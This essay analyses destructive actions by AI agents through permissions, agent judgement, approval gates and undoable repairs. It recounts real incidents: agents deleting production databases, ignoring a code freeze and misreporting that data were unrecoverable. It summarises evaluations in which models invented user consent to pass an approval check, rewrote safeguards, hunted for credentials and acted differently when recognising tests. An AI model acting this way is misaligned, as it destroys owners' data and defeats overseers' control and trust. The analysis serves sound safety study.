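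The studies do not show that agents make worse choices than people with the same access. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but their reports give no error rates for work done with or without the tools.

### Where the remedy stops

The same experiments support the permissions view of how to fix the problem. Parkinson and colleagues tried to steer the models by labelling each tool with its level of power and instructing them to prefer the least powerful one. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks finished without an over-powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. But for five of the eight models, that share stayed below a third even with the best combination of labels and instructions. With labels alone, agents often tried each limited tool once and then used an over-powerful one anyway. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using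 labels alongside enforced limits, not instead of them.

Yang and colleagues also used further training to cut Qwen3-8B's rate of premature over-powerful choices from 64.9% to 27.0%. Even the lower rate is too high for a company that can't risk losing a database, so it needs a limit that holds whatever the agent chooses.

Such a limit is easy to set when the agent never needs to delete anything. It is harder when the repair requires dangerous powers, because somebody has to decide in advance which faults the agent may fix. In Takayama's firewall test, AWS's list of permitted operations ruled out the right repair. If an administrator responds by widening the role, the agent can fix more faults but also do more damage. The powers that remain may not be safe either. Scaling down a deployment is routine work for an operations agent, yet it triggered the loss of the shop's disk.

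Roles also grow broader than anyone intended. AWS warns that drift from least privilege is common even at the second level of its maturity scale, where every agent has its own role. In Amazon's account of the December incident, the engineer's role had more permissions than expected. A least-privilege policy would therefore have helped only if someone had checked that the role complied with it.

Peer review is meant to catch harmful actions that a role's permissions still allow, but Amazon's phrase "mandatory peer review for production access" does not specify whether the reviewer examines each change or only approves access. If the reviewer examines each change, a colleague could have asked why Kiro was going to delete a working environment, which would have checked the agent's diagnosis as well as its permissions. If the reviewer only approves access, an engineer could get permission for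 a routine repair and hand the task to Kiro, which might decide to delete the environment after the review was over.

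## The view that the agent's judgement is to blame

Narrow roles and peer review limit the harm from a bad decision but do not improve the decision. A second view blames the decision itself. On this view, whatever permissions its owner gave it, an agent is defective if it guesses when it could check, ignores an instruction it has read, or forces a task through when it should stop. "Judgement" here means what the agent does when it has several options, such as whether it looks further, asks, gives up or acts, without assuming that it has an inner life.

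Permissions can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found that models given identical tools use them very differently. Agents also sometimes exceed the permissions their owners intended. An agent that searches a machine for a stronger credential than its own has made a bad choice before any system checks its permissions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the side of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails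 fix that*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one a service expected. Neither account identifies the credential or explains the mismatch. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a disk. It found the API token it needed for this in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also gave full rights over the account.

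The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway's service accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. This took nine seconds. The volume held production data, and because Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, the backups were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

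Railway confirmed to Live Science that it later recovered the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

The agent made two errors. It chose the *wrong remedy*, because deleting a disk doesn't fix a mismatched credential and would have been a poor choice even if the disk had held only test data. It also chose the *wrong target*, a production volume, while working on staging. There is no sign that it misidentified the cause, since the mismatch seems to have been real.

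Supporters of the permissions view can reasonably cite this incident as evidence. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

But the token doesn't explain why the agent, which lacked the means to delete the volume, went looking for them instead of stopping. An engineer who deleted a disk with a stray credential, without asking anyone, would have to answer for it even though the credential worked. Abdelwahab makes a related comparison between people, who stop and ask for help when they notice a mistake, and agents, which tend to keep going and may make things worse. Railway had an obvious interest in arguing that the agent was to blame. Crane, who had less reason to protect Railway or Cursor, blamed both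 companies and the design of the backups, and left the model's share of responsibility for a later article.

The agent also had written rules. One, in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. Another barred destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The second rule's literal wording did not cover a disk at a cloud provider, but an engineer would see that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to the disk. On the judgement view, an agent that can't see this shouldn't be trusted with the disk.

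### The freeze at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with it and posted the results on X. Lemkin had declared a freeze and instructed the agent in writing to make no more changes without explicit permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that alters a database's structure to match the code. The live database lost its records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

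Lemkin demanded an explanation, and the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. It called the deletion a "catastrophic failure" and admitted ignoring the freeze. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered it.

The agent's account is incomplete. If the queries came back empty before it ran the command, either the records were already gone and the command did not remove them, or the queries had failed and the agent mistook the failure for an empty database. Lemkin's posts don't establish which happened. The agent may therefore have misdiagnosed the fault as well as chosen the wrong remedy, but this matters less than usual because Lemkin's freeze ruled out every change. Even with a correct diagnosis, the agent should only have sent a message.

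Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from production ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures restrict the agent's access. Lemkin had complained that users had no way to enforce a freeze, which existed only as text the agent was supposed to obey.

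### What a confession is worth

Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had violated every principle it was given and had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", but the agent wrote it after the deletion, so it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than it looks.

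A language model generates an explanation of its actions from the text in its context, not from a record of its motives. By then, that text included the rules, the deletion and a question from an owner who had just lost a database. An apology listing each broken rule was a likely answer, whatever led to the deletion. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what the user seems to want.

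In the PocketOS incident, the claim that the agent believed the deletion would be confined to staging comes from the agent's own confession. The command and the damage would have been the same if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. Clearer volume labels might correct a mistaken belief, but they would do little if the agent doesn't check them.

People can check some parts of an agent's confession, but nobody can check in the same way whether it "panicked". Lemkin checked the Replit agent's statement that the data were beyond recovery and found it false. Crane compared the rules that the agent quoted with the real ones and found them consistent.

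What an agent writes before it acts is more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, describes a case from the company's own use in which a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model passed the check by inventing a quotation in which the user asked it to bypass the limit on deletions. Earlier messages showed that the model was already planning to delete a job because an experiment needed the computing power. Someone who saw only the request and the quotation would have concluded that the user had consented.

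Even the reasoning an agent wrote earlier is an imperfect guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents that accept false blame

Agents also accept blame for faults they did not cause, and then damage correct work while trying to fix them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September on 14 models and 365 tasks. Each task starts from verifiably correct work. In about half the tasks, the agent inherits the work with notes explaining it. In the rest, the agent does the work and verifies it first. The agent then encounters a claim, in a message, a file or elsewhere in its environment, that this work caused a later problem.

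The accusation is always false, but the agent can't prove it, because the decisive facts are in a system it can't reach. It still has good evidence for leaving the work alone, such as the ticket that approved it. The right response is to change nothing and ask for the missing facts. To measure harm, the team replayed a fixed set of events, such as customers connecting to a website, and counted how many failed after the agent finished.

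| Model | Runs in which it accepted the blame, at least partly | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to fix it. The certificate is the file that lets browsers open an encrypted connection to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol found no replacement and acknowledged that removing the certificate's entry would take the site off encrypted connections, but it removed the entry anyway. All 60 replayed connections succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it. Three other models, given the same evidence, kept the certificate and asked the provider to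 verify it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's own messages show that it understood the system, which was common among the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely accepted blame, yet in 59% of the runs where it did damage, it had first cited the evidence for leaving the work alone. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, nearly always confessed before making the harmful change. Better diagnosis might help Qwen, but Sonnet had usually gathered the evidence already and then acted against it.

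The setting resembles operations work, where an agent often starts from a ticket or a manager's message that already names a suspected cause. Accusations did more harm when they came from someone in authority. When they appeared in a project's standing instructions, agents accepted the blame and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Agents were somewhat less likely to defend work they had finished and verified minutes earlier than work they had inherited with notes.

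The experiments also give reason to doubt that the model alone is at fault. Mao and colleagues ran three of the models in different *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in one harness and 43.1% in another, although it recognized the evidence about equally well in both. MiniMax-M3 did the most damage in the harness where Grok did the least. An operations agent's judgement therefore depends on both its model and its harness, and a company that tests the model in a different harness may not learn how the agent it buys will behave.

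Every accusation in the test was false, so a model that refused to change anything would get a perfect score but be useless for repairs. Mao and colleagues suggest adding true accusations in future tests. The current damage rates show that agents give up correct work too easily, but not which model best distinguishes true accusations from false ones.

### Scores for avoiding destruction

Developers now test their models for destructive behaviour before release, and the scores have improved quickly. OpenAI's September results compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

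| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action in workplace software | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Working around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get past a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

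The workplace test is a fair test for wrong-target errors because it has ambiguous instructions and resources that are easy to confuse. Every task can also be completed safely. But the test uses software for things like email, project management and sales, so a model that never deletes the wrong sales record might still delete the wrong disk on a production system.

The test of warnings resembles the start of the PocketOS incident more closely, because it begins just after the model has met an obstacle. Astra still looked for a way around the obstacle in about a fifth of attempts, though mostly where little was at stake. For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI took past requests from its own staff, had each model continue the work with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag bad behaviour. OpenAI's examples of severe misbehaviour include deleting cloud data without approval. In one of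 Astra's 34 cases, the model rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production so that it would admit the code the model had.

Anthropic has a more direct test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, its April 2026 summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on an evaluation of destructive actions in production: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Crane had stressed that PocketOS used the best model on sale, to head off the reply that it should have bought a better one. That model was Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview, announced that April, failed about a tenth as often.

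Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Researchers who examined the model's internals found signs that it registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. This fits the certificate case, where the model had the relevant knowledge and acted against it. In September Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did. In the company's own use, Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

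A model may behave better in a test than at work if it recognizes the test. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI left those tasks out, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe cases, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the internal signals of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, treating the situation as a test shaped a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

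The commentary *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* accepts OpenAI's improvement on destructive actions but rejects using failure counts on everyday tasks to draw broad conclusions about a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match those of its users and makers. An operations team can set that dispute aside, because it needs to know how often the model will delete the wrong thing on the team's own systems. A score from email and sales software is only a rough guide to that.

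### Rules, training and permission to fail

The usual reply to the judgement view is that companies can't act on it. PocketOS and Lemkin both gave their agents written rules, and the agents broke them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that protection has to come from the systems the agent calls.

The experiments support a milder conclusion. Mao and colleagues gave two models in four harnesses a rule that required new, checkable evidence before any rollback, deletion or reversal of verified work. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. With a gate outside the agent that blocked irreversible commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again, the share was only slightly lower, at 11.9%. In OpenAI's workplace test, a written policy on when to ask was enough to reduce the older model's rate of destructive actions to 0.0%.

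The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar effect when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages. A precise rule can therefore prevent most, but not all, of the damage.

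Training could change what an agent does when no rule fits, but it can also teach the wrong habit. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some of its practice tasks rewarded destructive actions. A few showed the model a login screen without a password, and the model earned credit for guessing one or, in extreme cases, for creating new API keys to get in. In a later test with similar login screens, every Claude model tried to obtain credentials in every run. Anthropic then audited all its practice tasks of this type, found that about half rewarded cheating or left room for it, and removed those from future training.

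This shows how a developer can produce an agent that treats a missing credential as a problem to solve. It supports the judgement view in one respect, because the developer has to fix a fault that comes from training, and no customer can remove it by writing a better instruction. It doesn't explain PocketOS, which used an earlier model and a different kind of task.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a proposed standard for its own models, addresses the same habit. The draft, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. An agent that followed the draft at Replit would have reported the empty queries and waited. Leaving the work unfinished would matter most during an outage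 at night, when nobody may read the agent's report for hours.

PocketOS would have been a harder case for such a standard. A model can learn to stop when a system refuses it, but the PocketOS agent met no refusal after it found the token, because the token worked. To stop there, it would have had to consider whether anyone had meant it to use that token. Despite its better scores, Astra drew more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials. In one severe case, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read the company's messages.

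## The view that a person must approve every destructive step

An *approval gate* makes an action wait for a person's consent. People who favour gates accept that narrow permissions and better models help, but they want someone accountable for the result to make the final decision on anything destructive. If the PocketOS agent had needed Jer Crane's consent to delete the volume, Crane could have pointed out that the token was for web domains and that a staging task gave no reason to delete a disk.

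Supporters of this view mainly argue that a wrong deletion can destroy years of data, while an unnecessary question usually takes only a few minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial work to repair. People seldom report a mistake they fixed in a minute, so both shares are probably lower for agents' mistakes in general.

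A reviewer may also know things that logs and performance figures don't show, for example that a colleague is halfway through moving a database, or that a customer's only copy of some data sits on a server labelled "test". Developers seem to want to review risky changes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The same share had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task. An approval requirement also doesn't rely on the agent to recognize when it should hand over to a person.

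### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club is an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 a coding agent deleted its course platform, with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev (2026), the founder, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

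Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same Terraform project as the course platform, although Claude advised keeping them apart. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran Terraform's plan and then apply commands. Grigorev expected five or six new resources but saw about a hundred listed. The state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and started to build a second one. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it had already created some duplicates when Grigorev stopped it.

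Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While the agent was using AWS's command-line tool, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the new one.

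The agent then wrote that it could not finish the job that way and would run "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command. By about 11 p.m. the database, the network, the cluster and the load balancers were gone.

Grigorev was calm at first because AWS took a snapshot every night at 2 a.m., but the snapshots had disappeared too. When a customer deletes a database, AWS also deletes its automated backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to keep them, and its documentation warns that deleted backups can't be recovered. But after Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, AWS's staff found a snapshot that his account no longer showed. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table of course answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

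### One command and two state files

"Terraform destroy" removes whatever the state file in the current folder records, according to HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, the tool's official documentation. Because the command doesn't name a target, the swap changed what it would remove even though its text stayed the same.

| State file in the folder | What it recorded | What "terraform destroy" would remove |
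|---|---|---|
| The new one, from that evening | The duplicates built before Grigorev stopped the agent | The remaining duplicates |
| The old one, from the archive | The course platform, including its database | The course platform |

The agent's argument was sound for the new file, and running the command with that file would have been a tidy way to finish. But the old file contained no record of the duplicates, so with that file the command couldn't do the job the agent had chosen it for.

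This was a wrong-target failure. The agent correctly identified an accidental second copy as the problem, and deleting that copy was a reasonable remedy. Grigorev's accounts don't show whether the agent noticed that the file it unpacked described production. It may have overlooked the swap, or it may have known about the new file but not worked out what the command would now do.

### What Grigorev saw and what he needed to see

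The deletion is ambiguous evidence for approval gates. No gate was working that night, because Claude Code was skipping its permission requests and the agent ran Terraform with the option that skips Terraform's own confirmation. But a person who teaches Terraform read the agent's reason before the command did the damage. He told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the production state file and run destroy by hand, because he knows what that does.

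The argument he read for the method was true in general, but it contained nothing about which resources the command would remove. An hour earlier he had caught the agent's first mistake within moments because he was looking at a list, and a hundred items made no sense. Terraform's confirmation step, which the agent skipped, would have given him a second list.

A bare list might not have been enough. The duplicates came from the same description as the originals, so a plan to delete either set would have contained many of the same names. Grigorev also kept his development and production databases in one state file. He needed a list that marked each item as production or not and included details, such as age or amount of data, that distinguished an hour-old copy from the original. He would also have learned from a warning that the automated backups would be deleted too.

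Many approval requests don't give people enough information to judge what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which an uninformative request contributed to the problem. For example, a user who asks an agent to replace one word in a file may be asked to approve a dense shell script with no explanation of its effect.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the problem lies in an earlier step, as it did with the swapped state file. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

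| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

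Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from arranging them around the effect could be due to chance, and there was none for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either layout. Even with the best layout, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, but an operations team should still expect a well-designed gate to miss some deletions.

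The approval also has to apply to the exact action the reviewer examined. Terraform, for example, can save a plan and later carry out only the changes in it, so a person approves a fixed list instead of a command whose effect can change before it runs.

### Approval by habit

An informative approval request is of little use if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

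Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

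Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no data of their own at risk, and an engineer guarding a company's database would probably take more care. The fall over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

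In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are for routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they see a whole course of action, though perhaps often as a matter of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, as Grigorev's did.

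Developers' descriptions of their own habits support the same conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' study, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. People working on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

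*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence in favour of approval gates. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, fatigue should weaken a gate that covers only destructive steps less than one that covers every step. However, these answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a plainly dangerous command.

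Asking for approval less often doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules for categories such as deleting and spending, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. In that group, about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, because people had mostly set their rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked.

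An approval rule for destructive steps also needs software that can recognize them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that agents reach through a common connection standard. The standard lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or non-destructive, but many makers don't. If every application asked for approval before using any unlabeled tool, users would get requests for 82.6% of the pairings of an application with a flagged but harmless tool, up from 32.5%. This would catch more deletions but also train people to click "yes".

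Peer review, Amazon's remedy after the Cost Explorer outage, may become less careful in the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change.

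### The cost of waiting

Even the slowest group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took less than 40 seconds to decide, but during an outage, most of the delay comes from finding someone to ask. At 3 a.m., an engineer has to wake up, open a laptop and understand the fault while customers wait.

Invented figures for the shop illustrate when requiring approval is worth the delay. Suppose the shop loses $100 for every minute it can't take payments and approval adds ten minutes, so each request costs $1,000. A wrongly deleted order history costs $500,000. If the reviewer catches half of all wrong deletions, requiring approval saves money when more than one in 250 proposed deletions is wrong (0.5 × $500,000 ÷ 250 = $1,000). If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is about one in 68, and at 5% it is one in 25.

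An inattentive reviewer can therefore still be worth waiting for if the agent is unreliable. In Anthropic's tests of destructive actions, Claude Opus 4.6 failed about one time in 12 and Claude Mythos Preview about one in 125. Those rates don't measure the share of proposed deletions that are wrong, but if they did, a reviewer who caught only 5% of errors would justify the delay with Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview would need one who caught at least a quarter. This calculation leaves out correct repairs that the reviewer refuses, and including them would raise the catch rate needed in every case.

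Requiring approval for destructive steps would delay few urgent repairs, because most of them destroy nothing. The shop's agent could have restored the port number without waiting for approval. Delay is a stronger objection when deleting something is the quickest way to restore service, for example when old files have filled a disk and stopped a database.

The effect of tiredness is harder to judge, because none of these experiments tested engineers who had just been woken by an alert. Grigorev let the destroy command run at about 11 p.m., after an hour of cleaning up and while he was moving files between two computers. He blamed his reliance on the agent and overconfidence in his own Terraform skills, not the late hour. Still, engineers who are half asleep when they face the hardest approval decisions are likely to do worse than the daytime figures.

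### Grigorev's rule and Google's gateway

After the deletion, Grigorev stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He also turned on deletion protection and began keeping backups outside Terraform's control. In February the deletion went ahead because he didn't object. Under the new rule, nothing is destroyed until he runs the command, so a moment's inattention leaves the database in place. Typing the command himself also gives him a reason to read the plan first. But he told Rootly that he is probably still overconfident, and the rule doesn't protect him from that.

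One person who occasionally changes a small system can approve every destructive step. Google has far more alerts and uses software to decide which actions need a person's approval. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that responds first to alerts. It is allowed to repair minor incidents alone, but an engineer has to approve its critical operations. It can't run commands on production directly and has to submit each proposed action to a separate gateway.

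The gateway first performs a dry run, which predicts the action's effects without changing anything. It checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way. If the risk score is high or production is behaving abnormally, it sends the request to an engineer instead of letting the agent act alone. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

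A similar gateway could have stopped the DataTalks.Club deletion at two points. The dry run would have listed the course platform's database, and there was no open incident to justify removing it. Both checks work at any hour and don't depend on whether the agent's explanation sounds logical.

Google's design should also reduce fatigue, because engineers see only the requests that the software rates as risky. But a dangerous action with a low risk score never reaches a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often that happens, or for how often engineers refuse requests. If engineers approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the dry run and the automatic checks provide most of the protection.

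## The view that agents may act alone if their actions can be undone

If engineers approve nearly everything an agent proposes, a company could stop asking for their approval and instead make sure it can reverse whatever the agent does. People who take this view expect agents to keep misreading faults, but want each misreading to waste only the time it takes to try a repair, see it fail and undo it.

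This view is appealing because waiting for approval can take longer than trying several repairs. In the invented shop, each approval takes ten minutes. Suppose that each attempted repair takes three minutes, including the undo if it fails, and that a reviewer always ensures that the first repair is the right one. With approval, the shop is working again after 13 minutes. An agent that acts alone and picks the right repair with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, or 3/*p* minutes, which is less than 13 minutes whenever *p* is above about 23%. An agent that is wrong three times out of four would therefore still restore the shop sooner, on average, than one with an infallible reviewer, as long as a wrong attempt does no harm beyond the delay.

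### Transactional no-regression

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked this idea out in detail in *STRATUS*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They point out that repairing a fault often doesn't require knowing its cause. For example, moving programs off a faulty machine restores service whichever part of the machine broke.

STRATUS is an operations agent made up of four smaller agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses repairs that fail. Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

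The safety rule for STRATUS is *transactional no-regression*. In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or leave no trace. To apply this to repairs, STRATUS needs a number for how bad the situation is. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a system in state *s* as

μ(*s*) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers, such as a maximum response time), and |L| is the lost capacity, measured as the number of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers. With made-up weights of 1, 3 and 5, a system with two alerts, one violation and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 2 + 3 + 10 = 15. A system that is completely down has infinite severity.

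The rule depends on three assumptions. Only one agent at a time may change the system, and it has exclusive access while it does so. Undo restores exactly the state that STRATUS recorded before the repair. A single repair contains at most *K* commands.

Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20 after trying limits from 3 to 30 steps and finding that success rates levelled off at about 15. They chose the number to make the agent effective, and it does little to limit damage. The shop's agent went from restarting a pod to deleting a disk in fewer than ten changes.

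Each repair follows the same cycle:

1. **Checkpoint.** STRATUS records the current state.
2. **Execute.** The mitigation agent runs its commands in order.
3. **Commit or undo.** STRATUS measures severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

Whenever the mitigation agent changes a resource, STRATUS saves the command and the resource's earlier state on a stack. The undo agent starts at the top of the stack, so it reverses the latest change first. If an agent had changed one deployment twice, undoing the older change first would leave the deployment in its middle version. To restore a resource, the undo agent resubmits the old description to Kubernetes, which makes the cluster match it.

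### The proof and the bad image

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting value, *b*, in any state that agents can observe between repairs. The proof is by induction. When the detection agent finds the failure, severity is *b* by definition. Now suppose that severity is at most *b* at some later point, and consider what can happen next:

- An agent reads something. The state doesn't change, so neither does severity.
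- A repair commits. The commit test lets this happen only if severity is no higher than before the repair, so it is still at most *b*.
- A repair fails and the undo agent reverses it. Faithful undo brings back the earlier state, in which severity was at most *b*.

Severity is therefore still at most *b* after any step, and the same reasoning covers the step after that.

In one of the paper's examples, severity is 15 at the checkpoint. The agent scales a service to zero, switches it to a faulty *image* (the packaged program from which Kubernetes starts pods) and scales it up to three copies. Severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Because severity is now higher than at the checkpoint, the undo agent reverses the changes, and severity returns to 15.

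| Repair | Severity during the repair | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade to a good image | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Upgrade to a bad image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

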